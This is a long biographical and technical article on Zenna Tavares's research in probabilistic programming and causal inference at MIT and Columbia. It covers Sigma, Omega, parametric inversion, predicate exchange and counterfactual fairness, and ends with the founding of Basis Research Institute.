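# Zenna Tavares: from probabilistic programming at MIT to co-founding Basis

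## Who Zenna Tavares is and the ideas behind his work

Zenna Tavares is a computer and cognitive scientist who studies how people reason from limited evidence and how a machine could do so. He co-founded Basis Research Institute, a nonprofit AI research organisation. Basis lists him as a director, while Mintz's *From Agents to World Models* (2026), a law firm's notice of a panel that April, gives his title as president. He took his doctorate in cognitive science and statistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher in its computer science and AI laboratory. He then worked in Columbia University's Data Science Institute. The Zuckerman Institute, Columbia's centre for research on mind and brain, describes him as its first Innovation Scholar in *Can Machines Learn Like Humans?* (2023).

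In a 2022 talk, *Blueprints for a Universal Reasoning Machine*, Tavares set the goal of a machine that could express every form of knowledge and automate every form of inference. It would have to cover both the slow thinking of a mathematician proving a theorem and the fast, unconscious thinking that lets a person tell where a sound came from. He counted deep learning among the advances such a machine would grow out of, but his own starting point is a different kind of program.

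### Programs that make random choices

An ordinary program gives the same output every time it gets the same input. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so its results vary from run to run, and the program as a whole describes a probability distribution over those results. Three lines are enough for a small one:

```
rain      = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.1)
wet       = rain or sprinkler
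```

Here `flip(0.2)` is a weighted coin that comes up true one time in five. It rains with probability 0.2, a sprinkler runs with probability 0.1 whatever the weather, and the grass is wet if either happens.

These lines are a small model of a garden that specifies what causes what, as well as the probabilities. *Patterns of inference*, a chapter of the web textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, defines causal dependence by how a program runs, saying that A depends on B if the computer ever has to work out B in order to work out A. By this definition, the wetness of the grass depends on the rain, but the rain doesn't depend on the wetness.

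A neural network stores knowledge differently. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions, and training changes them until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down that rain wets grass, and if the network learns to predict wet grass from a picture of clouds, that knowledge is spread across the numbers in a form that people find hard to read.

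In a 2022 profile by the Columbia University Data Science Institute, Tavares described most machine learning as "bottom up" because it starts from massive data sets and finds patterns in them. He described his own approach as more "top down". He starts with a causal model of how the parts of a situation affect one another, then brings in the data. "It's not a new idea," he said, but he thought the new part was that computer languages had become general enough to represent such models and derive conclusions from them "semi-automatically".

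The argument for working this way is that a theory can be reused. The *Introduction* to the same web textbook points out that if the mind were a set of programs from inputs to outputs, it would need a separate program for every task. Newton's laws, by contrast, apply to endlessly many arrangements of bodies, and a physicist can use them to work out where a body will be or where it started. This argument is strong against a network trained for one task but weaker against a large language model, which is a single network that takes questions on almost anything. The garden program still differs from a language model because anyone can read it, see which assumption an answer depends on, and change that assumption.

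The drawback is that somebody has to supply the model. If the neighbour has a hose and the program leaves it out, the conclusion may be wrong even if every calculation is correct. According to Columbia's profile, Tavares finds building models that reflect the real causal relationships one of the hardest parts of his work.

### Three questions about wet grass

The garden program has only four possible outcomes, so a table can list them all. The last column shows what would have happened on the same day with the sprinkler switched off.

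| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Grass wet? | Wet with the sprinkler off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | 0.18 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | 0.08 | yes | no |
| no | no | 0.72 | no | no |

Conditioning means revising the probabilities in a model to account for an observation. Suppose someone sees wet grass. This rules out the dry row. The other three rows add up to 0.28, and rain accounts for 0.20 of that, so the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. The probability that the sprinkler was on also rises, from 0.1 to about 0.36.

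If the observer then learns that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Statisticians call this explaining away. It is a main topic of *From A Priori Dependence to Conditional Dependence*, a teaching chapter that runs in Omega, the programming language Tavares developed with colleagues at MIT. Rain and the sprinkler are independent until the observer sees the grass, after which learning about one changes the probability of the other.

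Now suppose the same person wets the grass with a hose. The grass is as wet as before, but the probability of rain stays at 0.2. This is an intervention, which sets a variable by force and so changes its effects but not its causes. In the program, it means replacing the third line with `wet = true`. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the standard theory of such operations, and *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a textbook section, adapts an example of his in which the season influences both the rain and the sprinkler. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, and so about rain, but turning it on by hand is not. A record of how often wet grass and rain occur together would give the figure of 0.71, but it wouldn't show that the figure stops applying when someone wets the grass with a hose.

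The remaining question is a counterfactual. Given that the grass is wet, would it still have been wet if the sprinkler had been off? Answering this takes both earlier operations, with conditioning first. Conditioning on the wet grass keeps the three wet rows. The intervention then switches the sprinkler off in each of those rows, leaving the rain as it was, and the last line of the program runs again. The grass stays wet in the two rainy rows, which hold 0.20 of the 0.28, so the answer is again about 0.71.

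It matches the earlier figure only because, in this garden, the grass would have stayed wet exactly when it had rained. Similar-sounding questions have different answers. If someone disables the sprinkler before anyone has looked at the grass, the probability of wet grass is 0.2. If the observer sees that the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, the probability is 1, because the wet grass has already been observed.

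The counterfactual works because it holds the chance events of the actual day fixed. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) sets out Pearl's definition, in which a causal model has one equation for each variable, and each equation takes that variable's direct causes plus an "error" term that stands for everything else. In the garden example, the two coin flips are the error terms. Tavares's Columbia profile gives a larger example with the same structure, in which someone uses infection rates to work out how easily a disease spreads, then asks whether the rates would have been lower under a different public policy.

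### Why the computation is hard

Inference is the computation that carries out conditioning. For the garden, it takes a few seconds with a pencil, but the table grows quickly as a program makes more choices. The table for a program with thirty yes-or-no choices has more than a billion rows. A program that can call itself may have no limit on how many choices it makes, and some of its runs may never stop.

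In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum define conditioning as guess-and-check, which needs no table: run the program, test whether the result agrees with the observation, and if it does not, discard the run and start again. The test is a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the values in the program. For wet grass, 28 of every 100 runs pass, so getting one usable run takes fewer than four attempts on average. For an observation with a probability of one in a million, it takes a million attempts on average. For an exact reading of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature to unlimited decimal places, the chance of a match is zero and the loop never ends. Goodman and his co-authors describe the procedure as effective "if not generally practical".

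Working systems therefore approximate. Some start from a run of the program that fits the observation and move randomly to similar runs, while others train a neural network to guess likely explanations. These methods can be very fast on some programs and poor on others, and when a language lets people write any model they like, they will write many that these methods handle poorly. As a doctoral student, Tavares was working on another approach. In a 2015 talk, *Probabilistic Programs Which Make (Common) Sense*, he described running programs in reverse, so that a program that draws a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene could take a picture and recover the most probable scene.

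### Programs as a model of thought

Tavares came to these tools through cognitive science. At MIT he worked with the group of Joshua Tenenbaum, who has spent about twenty-five years modelling human thinking as approximate probabilistic inference. The idea is attractive because it offers an explanation of how people learn so much from so little. A mind that already has a model of how things work can infer a lot from one or two observations, as the observer does with the grass.

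Probability alone doesn't explain how people can think about situations they have never met. An old explanation, the "language of thought", is that people combine concepts into thoughts much as they combine words into sentences. Programs can be combined in this way too. *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) had already put conditioning on programs at the centre of an account of common sense. Goodman and colleagues make the language-of-thought claim exact by proposing that a concept is a function with random choices, written in a probabilistic language that can express any distribution a computer can sample from.

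Their main example is tug-of-war. Each player has a fixed strength, belongs to a team, and may be lazy in a given match. The team that pulls harder wins. These few definitions imply that beating someone who goes on to beat three other people is good evidence of strength, and that the evidence weakens if the loser wasn't trying. The same definitions still work when a new player arrives or the teams grow. People reason about such matches in much the same way.

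Experiments also support this view. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes a model he built with Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model reconstructs the scene from an image, runs rough physics simulations a few moments forward, and counts how often the tower falls. Its answers closely tracked people's judgements, with no training on the task. The same simulations did almost as well on a new question, whether bumping the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones.

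Tenenbaum contrasts this with a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which language models with vision could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match human judgements of stability. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the comparison is a poor guide to what neural networks can do now. The older argument that networks cannot combine ideas as symbols do is also disputed, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) calls that inability "alleged". Neither point undermines the tower result, because it concerns people, but the result shows only that the program predicts people's answers, not that anything like it runs in their heads.

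Tavares faced that question in a recorded public discussion, described in a listener's notes, *Learning salon* (2021). He presented Galileo's argument about the moon as a probabilistic program that chooses between a smooth sphere and a rugged surface, computes how each would look, and compares the result with the view through a telescope. One participant objected that Bayesian models are not plausible accounts of neurons, and the note-taker was not sure that Tavares had an answer. Another said that the hard part is having a sophisticated model of the world to begin with, and that the theory offers no help with that. Tavares held that every kind of reasoning is algorithmic, but agreed that existing formalisms do not come close to explaining meaning.

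The second objection is more damaging, and Tenenbaum accepts a version of it. In every domain where these models predict human judgements well, scientists wrote at least part of the code. He asks, "How would all this code (or its analog) get into people's heads?"

### Programs that write programs

One possible answer comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that fit given examples or requirements. Armando Solar-Lezama, the MIT professor Tavares worked for as a postdoctoral researcher, is a leading figure in the field, best known for a technique called sketching. In sketching, the programmer writes the parts of a program that are clear and leaves holes for the rest. A solver proposes code for the holes, a checker looks for a case where that code fails, and each failure becomes a new example for the solver's next attempt.

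In the garden example, suppose the third line reads `wet = rain ? sprinkler`, with the connecting word missing. Suppose also that there are notes on three days, and that the grass got wet with rain alone and with the sprinkler alone, but stayed dry with neither. These notes rule out "and", but they fit both "or" and "exactly one of the two". Seeing whether the grass gets wet on a fourth day, with both rain and the sprinkler, would show which is right. Real problems have far more missing pieces and far more candidates for each, and the search can become as unmanageable as inference does.

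According to Columbia's profile, Tavares's postdoctoral research used automated reasoning and learning to help with programming, and also used programming to improve systems that learn. At Basis, he leads a project called *Emulating intuitive scientific discovery*, which applies synthesis to the question Tenenbaum raised. The project aims to build a system that observes everyday devices and works out how each one behaves, expressing the behavior as code like that in a video game.

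## Doctoral work at MIT: running programs in reverse and reasoning with statistics

Tavares took his doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but his advisor was Armando Solar-Lezama, the program synthesis researcher he later worked for as a postdoc. TWIML AI's *Inverse Programming for Deeper AI with Zenna Tavares* (2018), a podcast interview, describes him as a student in both that department and the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). His thesis, *Imaginative reasoning in probabilistic programs*, which he finished in February 2020, spans cognitive science and computer science. It starts from the human ability to imagine worlds that could have existed but didn't, and presents programming languages and algorithms.

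In its abstract, Tavares introduces two new forms of inference for probabilistic programs. Distributional inference uses statistics such as averages and rates, where older methods use individual observations. Causal inference handles counterfactuals and questions about whether one event caused another. He also introduces two algorithms, parametric inversion and predicate exchange. Together, he wrote, these contributions "shrink the gap between human and machine reasoning". That claim is about what machines can now compute, and his papers on distributional inference and the two algorithms didn't test people.

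### Sigma and the picture problem

The work on running programs in reverse began with a language called Sigma, which Tavares presented in his 2015 talk on common sense. He described it as the modern form of a project from George Boole's *The Laws of Thought* (1854). The book is famous for Boolean algebra, but half of it is about probability. Boole wanted a general method for calculating the probability of any event from the probabilities of other events logically connected to it.

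The talk's main example, the program that draws a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, is hard to run in reverse because many scenes give the same picture. A small ball near the camera can cover the same pixels as a large one farther away. Guess-and-check is impractical because a randomly chosen scene will almost never match a given picture exactly.

Sigma combined statistical inference with program analysis and constraint solving, which can establish facts about many possible runs of a program at once. According to *Inference Queries*, a page of Sigma.jl's documentation, a question about a probability returns a lower and an upper bound, and the true answer is guaranteed to lie between them. Most approximate methods give no such guarantee. But according to the same page, these questions work only in problems with fewer than about ten dimensions, roughly the number of separate random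 quantities. Describing one sphere's position, radius and colour already takes seven numbers. Finding a likely scene is a different task from bounding a probability, but the limit suggests that such guarantees were far from practical for realistic pictures.

### Inverting a program that has no inverse

In a later talk at the same conference, *Running Programs In Reverse for Deeper A.I*, Tavares argued that many hard problems in human and artificial intelligence amount to running a program from output to input. His examples included seeing depth in a flat image, judging that a street is safe to cross by watching other people walk, and playing Jenga. He said program inversion was an old idea and his approach was one of the first to take it literally. A tool called ReverseFlow would read a program's source code, such as one written with the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and compile it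 into a second program that ran in reverse. The TWIML AI interview followed this talk and covered both ReverseFlow and Sigma.

The theory behind the tool is in Tavares and Solar-Lezama's *Parametric Inverse Simulation*, a 2016 workshop paper. Take a program that computes z = x + y. If someone observes that z is 7, the inputs could have been 3 and 4, or 10 and −3, or endlessly many other pairs. Addition therefore has no inverse in the usual sense. A parametric inverse takes an extra input, t, that picks one of the possibilities:

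```
x = t
y = 7 - t
```

With t = 3 it returns 3 and 4, and with t = 10 it returns 10 and −3. The definition requires soundness, meaning that every value of t gives a pair that adds up to 7, and completeness, meaning that every such pair comes from some value of t. An inverse that always returned 0 and 7 would be sound but incomplete because it would miss every other pair, while one that could return any two numbers would be complete but not sound. Completeness is easy to miss, and even the paper's own inverse for the larger of two numbers lacks it, because it never returns a pair in which the second number is larger.

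The method inverts a longer program by replacing each step with its parametric inverse and reversing the order of the steps. Suppose the program squares x and then adds y, and the result is again 7. The inverse first undoes the addition, which gives t for the square and 7 − t for y. Then it undoes the squaring, using a second parameter to choose between the positive and negative roots. If t is 4, then x is 2 or −2 and y is 3. If t is −4, the inverse is undefined because no real number has a square of −4.

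Tavares and Solar-Lezama dealt with such failures by moving an impossible value to the nearest possible one and recording how far it had moved as the error. An error of zero means the answer is exact. In this example the square becomes 0, the error is 4, and y is still 11, so running the program forward gives 11 instead of the observed 7.

So far the inverse finds inputs that could have produced the output, but doesn't give their probabilities. That requires a probability distribution over t. If x and y are two fair dice that add up to 7, the six possible pairs are equally likely, so each value of t from 1 to 6 should have probability 1/6. If the first die is loaded and shows a six half of the time, t = 6 should have probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/10. Choosing t evenly would still give pairs that add up to 7, but in the wrong proportions.

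Nobody can work out the right distribution for a large program by hand. The paper proposed training a neural network to choose the parameters so that the recorded errors stay small and the results spread evenly over the random draws that fit the observation. An even spread is the right target when all of a program's randomness comes from uniform draws. A loaded die, for example, can be simulated with a uniform draw between 0 and 1 by assigning half of the range to six. The paper reported no experiments, so it left open whether a network could learn the right distribution for something as complicated as a drawing program.

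Tavares kept working on the idea after the thesis. He and four co-authors presented *Parametric Inversion of Non-Invertible Programs* (2021) at a workshop. Co-author David Morejon also wrote an MIT thesis, *Parametric Inversion of Programs*, with Tavares and Solar-Lezama as advisors. In a July 2021 talk, *Running Programs Forwards, Backwards, and Everything In Between*, Tavares treated forward and reverse execution as two cases of the problem of computing the possible values of some of a program's variables from information about others. If z = x + y, for example, knowing z and x gives y = z − x without an extra parameter.

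### Letting a condition be nearly true

Predicate exchange runs the program forward and changes the test at the end. *Predicate Exchange* (Tavares, Burroni and colleagues, 2019) addresses conditions that people can easily state but that existing methods could not use. For example, a doctor may know that a patient's blood glucose fell below a critical level without having the measurements. One line of code can express this condition as a predicate on a glucose curve, but most inference methods also need a formula for how probable the observation is under each possible explanation. For a condition like this, there is usually no formula that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time.

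A yes-or-no test also gives a search nothing to follow. If x and y are continuous quantities and the condition is x + y = 7, a run that gives 6.99 fails just as completely as one that gives 600. The paper's remedy is to replace true and false with a degree of truth between 0 and 1:

```
degree of truth = exp(-r² / α)
```

Here r is how far the values are from meeting the condition, and α is a setting called the temperature. A run that meets the condition has r = 0 and scores exactly 1 at any temperature. The table shows two runs that miss it.

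| Temperature α | Misses by 0.5 | Misses by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.00005 |

At a high temperature, almost anything counts as nearly true, and as the temperature approaches zero, the test becomes the original yes-or-no one again. The method multiplies the degree of truth by the probability the model originally gave those values, and favours values with a higher product.

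Conditions can be combined with "and", which takes the smaller of their two degrees, or with "or", which takes the larger. To handle "not", the method keeps two degrees for every statement, one for the statement and one for its opposite, and swaps them. Subtracting the degree from 1 would not work, because a value of −0.1 makes "not greater than zero" completely true, but the subtraction would give it a degree well below 1.

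The search uses chains, each of which starts from one run of the program and makes a long series of small random changes, tending to stay where the product is high. The condition only weakly constrains a hot chain, which wanders widely, but it strongly constrains a cold chain, which can get stuck near the first decent answer it finds. Tavares and colleagues ran several chains at once and regularly proposed that two of them exchange their current values, a technique from physics called replica exchange.

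Suppose the cold chain, at temperature 0.1, is at values that miss by 1, while a hot chain, at temperature 1, has found values that miss by 0.5. The rule compares the degrees of truth after the swap with those before it:

```
(0.08 × 0.37) / (0.00005 × 0.78) ≈ 850
```

(The result uses unrounded figures.) The model's probabilities cancel out because the same two sets of values appear in the numerator and denominator. A ratio above 1 means the swap always happens, so the cold chain continues from the better values. The opposite swap would happen about once in 850 proposals, which keeps the overall proportions right.

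The last step throws away every run that fails the original yes-or-no condition. Runs that meet it score 1 at every temperature, so the method can keep them from any chain. If the chains have run long enough, the remaining runs follow the exact distribution. This works for a condition such as x + y > 7, but with continuous quantities, x + y = 7 would leave no runs to keep. For conditions like that, the method skips the last step and uses an approximation at a temperature slightly above zero.

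One experiment returned to the picture problem of 2015. The model placed a random number of spheres in a scene, three on average, and the authors conditioned it on matching a given picture. Some of the recovered scenes contained overlapping spheres. When the authors added the condition that no two spheres intersect, the overlaps disappeared. This condition took one predicate to write, whereas a model that only produces separate spheres would be awkward to build. The paper shows this with example pictures but does not measure how closely the recovered scenes matched the original.

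The medical experiment used more data. A neural network that predicts glucose over time can drift to values no human body would produce, especially when a patient has few measurements. The authors tied one patient's predictions to a second patient's in more than 300 pairs. This sharply reduced the prediction error when the first patient's record was short, and had less effect as the record grew.

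They also compared the method with three others on an artificial problem, drawing points from a thin ring around zero. The points should average 0. In 100 dimensions, predicate exchange came closest, with averages of −0.0004 for a thicker ring and 0.009 for a very thin one, while simple rejection ran out of time on both. In one dimension, the very thin ring is two slivers, near 1 and −1, and predicate exchange did worse than the two other methods that finished. Its average of 0.47 implies that about three quarters of its points came from one sliver. The benchmark is weak, because a method that ignored the ring would also average about 0.

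The method can produce misleading measurements when a program branches. One of the paper's examples requires x to equal −100 if x is negative and sets no requirement otherwise. At x = −0.01 the method measures a miss of almost 100, although raising x by 0.01 would remove the condition. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Constraints for Inference with Declarative Knowledge* (2018), adds that the method can't recognise a condition that nothing could satisfy, such as x being both above 1 and below −1. The user has to rule out such conditions. In 2019 the authors wrote that it was still an open question which predicates suit this treatment in practice.

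### Conditioning on a statistic

Tavares and his colleagues built predicate exchange into Omega, the language that succeeded Sigma in his work. According to an abstract for JuliaCon, the Julia programming language conference, Omega grew out of the question "How can we say what we want to say in probabilistic languages?" Its developers wanted to be able to assert directly that a classifier is fair, that objects don't vanish from one video frame to the next, or that mice and humans are similar enough for data on one to inform a model of the other.

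In many probabilistic languages, a program makes its random choices as it runs. Omega separates describing a model from sampling it. All the randomness in a model comes from one random outcome, which can be pictured as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1. Every variable is an ordinary function of that list. In the garden example from the previous section, rain is true if the first number is below 0.2, and the sprinkler is on if the second is below 0.1. Conditioning on wet grass removes every list that leaves the grass dry.

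Fairness doesn't fit this scheme directly, because it is a property of rates. The probability of wet grass in the garden is 0.28, and it makes no sense to condition a program on a fixed number. But that probability would change if someone learned more about the day. Tavares, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *The Random Conditional Distribution*. They defined the random conditional distribution of X given Θ, written X ∥ Θ, as a random variable whose values are distributions. Each sample is produced by drawing a value of Θ and returning X conditioned on that value.

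Take wet grass given rain. With probability 0.2 it rains, and the probability of wet grass is 1. With probability 0.8 it stays dry, and the probability of wet grass is 0.1, from the sprinkler alone. The probability of wet grass is therefore a random quantity, either 1 or 0.1, and its average is still 0.28. Putting the sprinkler on the right of the bars gives a different pair of values with the same average. The authors took from Judea Pearl the view that such probabilities of probabilities need no new assumptions, because the original causal model already determines them.

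Fairness can be imposed as a condition on a random quantity. Suppose an employer's classifier has three possible settings, all equally probable at first, and women's acceptance rate must be more than 85% of men's.

| Setting | Men accepted | Women accepted | Ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
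| C | 40% | 38% | 0.95 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In Omega the requirement is a single expression, with the classifier's settings on the right of the bars:

```
prob(woman_accepted ∥ settings) / prob(man_accepted ∥ settings) > 0.85
```

If the programmer also put the applicants on the right, the program could meet the requirement by discarding inconvenient applicants and keeping an unfair classifier. Tavares and colleagues write that this is "clearly not what is meant by fairness".

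They compared Omega with WebPPL, an existing probabilistic language that can run one inference inside another, using a small weather model. To get expected rainfall by season in WebPPL, the programmer has to split the model in two, with the season in the outer part and everything else in the inner part. Switching to expected rainfall by cloud cover means splitting it again in another place, and the program grew from ten lines to about twenty-five. In Omega only the last line changes. They then picked pairs of variables at random from three small models and counted the lines they had to edit, which was always one in Omega and many in WebPPL. This is good evidence that Omega is more convenient, though they wrote all the edits themselves and tested exactly the operation they had built into Omega. The test doesn't show that Omega computes the answers any faster.

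In the first case study, they took a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income from gender, age, capital gains and capital losses. It had failed the check by FairSquare, a separate tool for verifying fairness. They let the classifier's settings vary around their trained values and conditioned on the ratio for women and men over 18 being above 0.85. Omega produced ten new classifiers in 30 seconds on a laptop, and all ten passed FairSquare's check. They started near the trained values to try to preserve accuracy, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the new classifiers were. This is a serious omission because a classifier that predicts a high income for everybody would also pass.

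The second case study concerned adversarial inputs, which are small changes to an input chosen to flip a classifier's answer. Tavares and colleagues used a tiny neural network, with two hidden neurons, that already withstood one standard attack on 97% of inputs, and they conditioned on a rate above 99%. Sampling ten networks took 86 seconds. On average, these withstood the attack on 98.8% of inputs, an improvement that still fell short of the condition, and the weakest managed 96.6%, no better than the original. The researchers attributed the shortfall to Omega estimating the rate from samples and to the inexact inference method. They presented both studies as demonstrations of what the language can express and said they were not trying to compete with specialised methods for fairness or robustness.

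## Causal reasoning, Columbia and the founding of Basis

After finishing his thesis in February 2020, Tavares became a postdoctoral researcher under Solar-Lezama and continued to collaborate with Tenenbaum's group. According to the Columbia University Data Science Institute, that collaboration used mathematical models, computer simulations and behavioural experiments to study how people learn and reason. Ria Das, then an MIT student, worked with Tavares, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum on modelling the discovery of causes in a commonsense setting.

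Das also co-authored *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021), which extended Omega to answer counterfactual questions. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In one of their examples, a patient's medication didn't work, and the question is whether it would have worked at twice the dose. Conditioning alone can't answer this, because conditioning on a dose the patient never took contradicts the facts.

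### How Omega answers "what if?"

The paper explains the method with a guessing game. A player picks a number, the computer draws a whole number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two are no more than 1 apart. The question is whether a player who picked 1 and lost would have won with 4.

```
choice = 1
draw   = random whole number from 0 to 6
win    = (draw - choice)² <= 1
```

Omega starts from the fact that the player lost. The player would have won on a draw of 0, 1 or 2, so the draw must have been 3, 4, 5 or 6, each equally likely. Omega keeps those four draws, replaces the first line with `choice = 4`, and runs the last line again. The player now wins on 3, 4 and 5 and loses on 6, so the probability of winning is 3/4. Someone who picks 4 before the draw wins with a probability of only 3/7. The probability is higher after the loss because the loss rules out 0, 1 and 2, on which 4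 would also have lost.

In code, the question is roughly `(win | do(choice → 4)) | lost`, where `lost` refers to the game he actually played. If `lost` referred to the altered game, the question would be whether he would have won with 4 given that he would have lost with 4, and the answer would always be no.

This works because the original program and the altered one share the single random outcome behind all of Omega's variables.

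Altering a program after the fact is harder. Take two lines:

```
x = 0
y = x + 1
```

Most languages work out y immediately, store the value 1, and keep no record that it came from x, so setting x to −1 afterwards leaves y at 1. Omega stores the definition of y and calculates its value only when something needs it, which programmers call lazy evaluation. When the user sets x to −1, Omega changes x everywhere it occurs in the stored definitions, and y comes out as 0.

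A programmer could get the same result by writing a second, altered copy of the model, but each new question would need another copy. Tavares and colleagues proved that `do` is more than a shorthand for code the language already allowed. They found two expressions that behave identically in every program without `do`, but when each is placed in the same program with `do`, one gives 1 and the other gives 0. If `do` were only shorthand for ordinary code, both would give the same answer.

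Most causal reasoning uses diagrams with a fixed set of variables and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Omega can also handle loops, recursion and models with an unknown number of objects. But an intervention in such a model can send the program down a different branch, where it makes different random choices. If the altered run gave one car's random number to another car, it would no longer describe the same day. Omega avoids this by tying the identity of each random variable to its place in the program.

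Interventions can also be subtler than forcing a variable to a fixed value. In an example adapted from Judea Pearl, a court orders an execution with probability 0.7. Riflemen A and B both fire on the order, A also fires out of nerves with probability 0.3, and the prisoner dies if either shoots. The chance of death is 0.79. Given that he died, the probability that he would have died even without A's shot is 0.70/0.79, or about 0.89, because B fires only on the order. One more line of code can make A calmer, which lowers the chance of a nervous shot from 0.30 to 0.25. Another can model an attempt to stop A that sometimes fails. Real policies also tend to have partial or unreliable effects.

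### A crash reconstructed from one picture

In the main experiment's hypothetical case, a car has hit a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle. An expert witness has a single frame of video, and the court wants to know whether the crash would have happened if the car had been traveling at the speed limit.

The model gives the car and the pedestrian uncertain positions and speeds. Before any evidence, the car's speed is around 12, and the speed limit is 14. The car brakes hard once the pedestrian is visible and otherwise keeps going. The program simulates what follows and draws each moment as a picture. Tavares and colleagues conditioned the model on one of these pictures matching the video frame and on a crash occurring. They then set the car's initial speed to 14 and ran the simulation again.

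The driver would still have crashed with high probability at the speed limit. One more line of code in the same model moves the obstacle 3 units, to test whether it was to blame. The experiment used predicate exchange, from Tavares's doctoral work, to match the picture.

The verdict depends on the assumptions that the driver brakes the instant the pedestrian comes into view and always brakes at the same rate. A court would want to examine both. But the experiment shows that someone could change either assumption and repeat the analysis, which is hard to do with an expert's unaided opinion.

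Omega can also apply the legal "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Omega takes one complete version of events and searches for a different value of the suspected cause that would have prevented the effect. The riflemen illustrate a well-known weakness of the test. If the order came and both men fired, neither shot passes alone, because the other would have killed the prisoner anyway. But the paper's definition allows testing several causes as a group, and the two shots together pass.

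### Omega and its rivals

Other probabilistic languages could already answer some counterfactual questions. In Pyro, users would run inference, alter the model, then simulate it with the results. Tavares and colleagues objected that this required manual workarounds and mixed up the model with the method of computing answers. In Omega, conditioning and intervening each produce a new random variable, which the user can condition or alter again. For example, if someone prevented a dangerous fall in a diabetic patient's blood sugar by giving the patient extra food at an unknown time, Omega can condition on the outcome to infer when the intervention took place.

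In *MultiVerse* (2019), a paper on a competing system, Yura Perov and colleagues also complained that counterfactuals in existing languages required redundant code and multiple models. They called an early version of Omega's causal language "commendable work" but left a comparison of the systems to future work. The case for Omega is therefore mainly about what a user can express in a few lines, rather than its speed.

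Omega's developers acknowledged that it has limits. It takes the causal model as given and can't discover one from data. A user can't intervene on a value that has no name, such as the `x + 2` inside `2*(x + 2)`, without rewriting the program. The main working version is in Julia, which doesn't use lazy evaluation by default, so this version is less flexible than the language the paper describes.

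### Columbia and counterfactual fairness

Tavares moved to Columbia between July 2021 and March 2022. pretalx's *Zenna Tavares*, the speaker page for a talk he gave in July 2021, lists him as a postdoc at MIT. DSI's *Research Scientists*, from a March 2022 Data Science Institute booklet, describes a joint appointment with the Zuckerman Institute. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* gives his title as associate research scientist, a rank he held in both institutes. He was also the first Alan Kanzer Innovation Scholar, a title the Zuckerman Institute still used for him in 2023. He had left by July 2025, when the Chinese writer 范阳 (2025), in *Basis*, quoted a biography from Tavares's website that described the Columbia post in the past tense.

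In his 2022 Columbia profile, Tavares said he wanted to build systems that could "assess and synthesize causally fair, including counterfactually fair" machine-learning models for decisions such as job applications and financial assistance. This goes further than the fairness test in his doctoral work, which compared the rates at which a classifier accepted women and men. A decision about an individual is counterfactually fair if that person would have received the same answer had he or she belonged to another group.

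The two standards can conflict. Suppose half of the men and half of the women applying for a job have engineering degrees, and the employer accepts only the men with degrees and the women without them. Men and women are accepted at the same rate, but changing only an applicant's sex would reverse every decision. An Omega-style program could detect this by conditioning on what is known about an applicant, changing the person's sex in the model, and running the decision again.

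The hard part is deciding what else should change. If sex influences people's choice of degree in the model, the intervention changes the degree too, and the verdict on the employer may also change. People who disagree about those influences will disagree about what is fair, and a programming language can't resolve that disagreement.

According to the profile, Tavares was giving a causal interpretation to fairness, trustworthiness and explainability. It doesn't define the last two, although under the but-for test, a rejection could be explained to an applicant by identifying a fact that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. Tavares considered the ability to ask "what if?" necessary, and he described all this as a goal, not as something he had achieved.

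### The founders of Basis

Tavares founded Basis with Eli Bingham and Emily Mackevicius. Startups.fm's *Basis Research* dates the founding to 2020, and filed.dev's *BASIS RESEARCH INSTITUTE* dates it to 1 December 2022. The December date can't be right, because ProPublica's *Basis Research Institute* includes a tax filing for the year ending June 2022, when Basis took in almost $3 million. No filing goes back to 2020. Mackevicius's *Curriculum Vitae* dates her role as co-founder and director from 2022, the year the organisation wrote its founding document. The best estimate is the first half of 2022, though Basis could have been legally formed a few months earlier, since that first tax year began in July 2021.

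For a time Tavares worked at both Columbia and Basis. MIT Technology Review's *Zenna Tavares*, a 2022 speaker biography, lists him as a Columbia research scientist and co-founder of Basis. Intellispect's *Basis Research Institute*, which reproduces parts of an early tax filing, lists him as working 16 hours a week as president.

Bingham came from the rival camp in probabilistic programming. He co-created Pyro, which Uber's AI laboratory released as open-source software. Bingham, Chen and colleagues explain in *Pyro Deep Universal Probabilistic Programming* that Pyro is built on Python and a standard deep-learning library, so it can handle large data sets and models with many variables. One of its components lets programmers change how a model behaves without rewriting it. Two more of Pyro's creators, Martin Jankowiak and Fritz Obermeyer, joined Basis part-time.

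Mackevicius is a neuroscientist who did her doctorate at MIT from 2011 to 2018, studying how birds learn to sing. She then went to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute to study birds with exceptional memories. Her time at both universities overlapped with Tavares's.

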